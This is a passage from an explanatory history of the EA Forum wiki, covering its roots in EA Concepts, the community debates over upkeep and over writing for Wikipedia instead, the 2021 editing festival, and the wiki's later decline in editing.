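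PriorityWiki, a wiki about cause prioritization, followed in June 2018. Eighteen months later, in the Forum discussion *Should we use wiki to improve knowledge management within the community?* (2019), one user explained why they did not feel like editing the wiki. Unlike with Forum posts, they expected no feedback, did not know who would read their work or when, and thought readers were unlikely to notice who had written it.

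In early 2020 Henry Stanley started another wiki, using pruned material from the old one. The notes of a discussion that February, *Local EA Wiki Discussion*, list the risk of information going out of date and the difficulty of attracting traffic among the drawbacks. Stanley appealed for volunteers among people stuck indoors in *Bored at home?*, and remarked in the comments that EA Concepts had not been touched in a long time, as far as he could see. Another commenter thought that a wiki would succeed only if it became the obvious place for everyone to edit, perhaps by joining with EA Concepts or the Forum, and if editors could earn a reputation for their work. Stanley later phased out his wiki in favour of the Forum's.

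### How the Forum wiki works

The Forum already had tags, labels that group posts by topic. Under the new system, most tags also became encyclopedia articles. A reader who clicks the tag "Moral uncertainty" sees an article about the subject, followed by a list of posts about it. The idea came from LessWrong, a related discussion site that shares much of its software with the Forum.

Not every topic works as both a tag and an article. "EA London Update" is a useful tag but makes no sense as an article, while an article on the economist Abhijit Banerjee is too narrow to be a useful tag. Gertler admitted that the arrangement could feel weird, and one commenter found it fundamentally confusing to present articles as modified tags.

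According to the *Effective Altruism Wiki FAQ*, anyone with a Forum account can edit articles or add a new one, which moderators then review. Only administrators can delete articles, and the Forum team has the final say in disputes. The wiki is much more open than EA Concepts was, though CEA kept control of the rules.

Pablo Stafforini, a long-standing Wikipedia editor, began work on the wiki with a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the community. Stafforini started with about 150 one-sentence articles ("stubs") for other editors to expand.

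Gertler gave four reasons for putting the wiki on the Forum:

- Hundreds of people visited every day, and even if only a few of them edited, the wiki might have more volunteers than any earlier attempt.
- The Forum's domain already ranked well in search engines.
- Each new post with a tag would automatically appear under the matching article.
- The Forum had paid developers who could add features and fix faults.

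The third advantage depended least on volunteers being good encyclopedia writers. People who tag their own posts keep the list of readings current without editing the article. On EA Concepts, a member of staff had to add each new reading.

### What carried over

A commenter asked why CEA could not use the content from EA Concepts to start the wiki. Gertler replied that CEA was using a lot of it, but that some entries were obsolete or did not suit the new format. By Stafforini's count, the wiki had about 115,000 words in September 2021. About 32,000 of them, more than a quarter, came from EA Concepts, 65,000 from Stafforini and 18,000 from volunteers.

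The EA Forum wiki's article on moral uncertainty shows how directly editors reused EA Concepts. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about facts such as tomorrow's weather. The EA Concepts entry discusses whether moral uncertainty can be rational and what people should do about it, and lists four answers. Their differences are clearer in an invented case where someone is 60% confident in a theory on which eating meat is harmless and slightly better than going without, and 40% confident in a theory on which it is seriously wrong.

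| Account | What it recommends | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Normative externalism | Follow the correct norms, even if you cannot know what they are | Avoid meat if eating it is in fact wrong |
| My favourite theory | Follow the theory you are most confident in | Eat the meat |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | Weight each theory's verdict by your confidence in it | Probably avoid meat |
| Parliamentary model | Give theories influence in proportion to your confidence and let them trade | Depends on the bargain |

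For the third account, suppose that eating meat scores +1 on the first theory and −10 on the second, and that avoiding it scores 0 on both. The expected score of eating it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, so the person should avoid it. Under the parliamentary model, the second theory's delegates have only 40% of the influence, but they might secure a decision against eating meat by conceding an issue that matters less to them.

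The entry raises two problems. One is a regress, since a person can also be uncertain about which of the four accounts is correct, and then about how to handle that uncertainty. The other is that the calculation above assumes +1 on one theory and −10 on the other are on the same scale, and there may be no principled way to establish that.

The EA Forum Wiki's *Moral uncertainty* adds a one-sentence definition at the top and repeats the old entry's paragraphs almost word for word, including the grammatical slip "there seems to be no principled ways". Editors turned most of the reading list into footnotes and added links to seven related articles, such as those on expected value and moral trade.

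While reorganizing several articles about the long-term future, one editor temporarily removed text imported from EA Concepts, hoping to reinstate it later, perhaps in revised form.

The Forum wiki did not keep the concept tree. The Forum article lists its seven links alphabetically and doesn't indicate which subjects are broader or which to read first. Gertler planned a page that would sort all the tags by category, but this would be much shallower than a tree with several levels.

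CEA's researchers had also hoped that the tree would reveal subjects nobody was studying. The wiki is poorly suited to this because the EA Forum's later rules require a new topic to be a central theme of at least three existing posts. This keeps out empty pages, but it also means that a neglected subject will usually have no page.

### The dispute over upkeep

The most persistent critic under Gertler's post was an anonymous commenter who wanted a dedicated wiki but doubted that CEA would maintain it. Several earlier attempts had failed, and the commenter expected this one to fail too unless CEA had thought very hard about what maintaining it would take in the long term. The commenter had found a former employer's internal wiki immensely valuable but also immensely difficult to keep up. Keeping it up took constant reminders, and editing had to be part of people's jobs.

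Gertler had guessed that, without paid staff, the wiki would need perhaps 15–20 hours of volunteer work a month. The commenter was sure this was far too little. Gertler explained that the figure was a bare minimum, enough for volunteers to check many articles about once a year and fix other users' edits as needed. At that level, he said, the wiki would decay somewhat but still be useful, and a few dedicated people could revive it more easily than start again. He suggested 125 hours a month for a wiki that grew and flourished, based on 500 articles at three hours each per year.

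The two estimates imply very different amounts of upkeep. Spread over 500 articles, 15–20 hours a month is 22–29 minutes per article per year, which is enough to check the links and add a reading, but hardly enough to rewrite an outdated explanation.

Gertler also questioned the comparison with a company's wiki. An article giving an old password becomes useless overnight, whereas an article on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, rarely becomes wrong all at once. This is a good reply for existing articles about ideas. It also suggests that EA Concepts, apart from its charity recommendations, could have survived for some time with little attention, although covering new ideas was harder.

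Stafforini agreed that the record of similar projects was discouraging. He had taken the first grant partly to find out whether he would enjoy the work, and had produced more than he promised. He estimated a chance of about 65% that he would either continue full-time for at least five years or find a suitable replacement. He thought one full-time writer, with support from CEA, would probably be enough to sustain growth and attract volunteers.

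The commenter was still worried, though less about Stafforini's motivation than about CEA's. CEA could replace a writer who lost interest, but only if it kept paying for the position. The commenter thought CEA had a history of underestimating what its projects would cost to keep running, and that this was probably why it had so often run too many. Gertler accepted that CEA had not always done this well, and planned to think more about sustainability once the wiki was running.

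### The case for Wikipedia

The same commenter asked why effective altruists did not write for Wikipedia instead, since it had far more readers, volunteers and languages and would force them to deal with opposing ideas. A sceptic of Stanley's wiki had made a similar argument the year before, adding that a small wiki would never show up in search engines. Gertler's plan partly addressed this problem by using a domain that already appeared in search results.

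Much of the disagreement was about notability, Wikipedia's test of whether a subject has had enough outside attention to deserve an article. Stafforini said that "patient philanthropy", the idea of investing money now to give more later, would have failed the test in 2021. The commenter saw the test mostly as an advantage, because articles on obscure subjects were the most likely to become outdated, and because effective altruists would eventually have to convince outsiders that their ideas were notable. Stafforini replied that a specialist encyclopedia serves a narrower audience and needs its own standard. Max Daniel, another participant in the thread, pointed out that most of the work of making an idea notable, such as publishing papers and founding charities, happens outside Wikipedia, and that the people doing it could use a wiki in the meantime.

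The other difficulty was paying for Wikipedia articles. Vipul Naik had sponsored articles on subjects related to effective altruism until, in Gertler's account, Wikipedia banned his top editor and its moderators froze the whole effort. Gertler did not see how CEA could pay for such articles without breaking Wikipedia's rules, but it could pay people to write for its own wiki. He also liked that the Forum's moderators answered to the effective altruism community, though that would be a drawback for anyone who wanted outsiders to test these ideas.

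Stafforini had spent a few months on the Wikipedia approach before starting the new project, with disappointing results. The commenter took this as useful evidence and deferred to him on notability, but still thought Wikipedia lacked some obvious articles, such as one on longtermism. Nobody in the exchange opposed doing both. Stafforini thought that improving Wikipedia's coverage full-time could be among the most valuable things a suitable person could do, and he and Darius Meissner were writing a guide for such editors.

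### The editing festival

In April 2021 CEA held an "editing festival" to recruit contributors. Gertler reported the results on 29 May in *The EA Forum Editing Festival is over!* and called the festival a qualified success. Views of tag and wiki pages rose from about 4,400 between 1 January and 24 February to about 16,700 between 1 April and 24 May. The average view also lengthened from 56 to 81 seconds.

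Part of the increase came from EA Concepts, because in April CEA tested redirecting some of its pages to the matching wiki articles. Between the same two periods, the old site lost about 4,000 views while the wiki gained about 12,000. Gertler called this a small fraction of the change, but if all the lost views had moved to the wiki, they would account for a third of it. EA Concepts must also have had at least 4,000 views in those first eight weeks of 2021, so people were reading the abandoned site about as much as the tag pages that were about to replace it.

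Dozens of people tagged posts written by others. One of them, Maria Shakhova, applied more than 800 tags, though she had written only one comment on the Forum. Together they tagged every post that had a score of at least 25 from readers' votes. In the first week of May they were adding about 100 tags a day, roughly three times as many as a month earlier. The rate then fell to about its earlier level, partly because there were fewer old posts left to tag.

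Few people wanted to write for the wiki, and almost all the edits came from Stafforini, his assistant Leonardo and Michael Aird, a prolific Forum user. CEA gave 13 people prizes totalling just over $5,000, paid as donations to charities, including $2,000 for Aird. Gertler passed on Stafforini's finding that other community wikis seemed to have failed mainly because they lacked contributors.

Being part of a busy site had therefore brought the wiki readers, but not many editors. CEA later let users vote on edits, a small step towards addressing the old complaint that nobody noticed who had improved an article. Stafforini doubted that the voting had made any difference.

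### After the paid work

Stafforini's motivation fell too. By late 2021 he was working on the wiki for about 20 hours a week, down from 35, and he had asked for an outside evaluation to help decide whether he should continue. The EA Infrastructure Fund then gave him another $31,300 for five months. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues write in *September-December 2021*, the fund's report on that period, that he was to spend 80% of his time on the wiki and 20% exploring other projects that might do more good. This appears to have been the wiki's last grant, and the money would have run out around the middle of 2022.

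The five years in Stafforini's forecast ended in March 2026, and by then he had moved on to other work. He writes in *About*, on his personal website, that he works at the research group Epoch AI and previously directed Tlön, a nonprofit that translates material on effective altruism. There is no sign of a full-time successor on the wiki. A 65% forecast should fail about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence about his judgement, but the anonymous commenter's worry about lasting support looks well founded.

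The articles have changed little since. The text of *Moral uncertainty* was last edited on 2 August 2023. *Wikis*, the article about wiki projects, dates from April 2022, and none of the Forum's articles on AI and existential risk discussed earlier was edited after August 2024. These articles cover central subjects that an active group of editors would probably have revisited by 2026, though they are too few to show how often the whole wiki is edited.

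Tagging has continued without them. The list under the EA Forum Wiki's moral uncertainty article includes more than two dozen posts from 2026, the latest from 27 November. The explanation above the list is still mostly text written for EA Concepts.

Some users had told Stafforini that they valued the articles mainly for these lists. Similarly, under the Forum's current rules, a new topic should have a couple of sentences defining the term and explaining how to use the tag, and moderators do not reject a useful topic because it lacks a full entry.

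### The old site

In May 2021 Gertler wrote that CEA might eventually "sunset" EA Concepts and replace it with links to the wiki. CEA does not seem to have announced when the original address closed. The copy hosted on Netlify was still online in October 2025. It is probably CEA's own, since the code in CEA's *effectivealtruism-concepts* repository was designed for Netlify, but anyone with the finished pages could have uploaded them.

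Newcomers now have other places to start. The menu on Effective Altruism's *Resources* page links to an introductory essay, answers to common questions, an online course, a handbook and the Forum.
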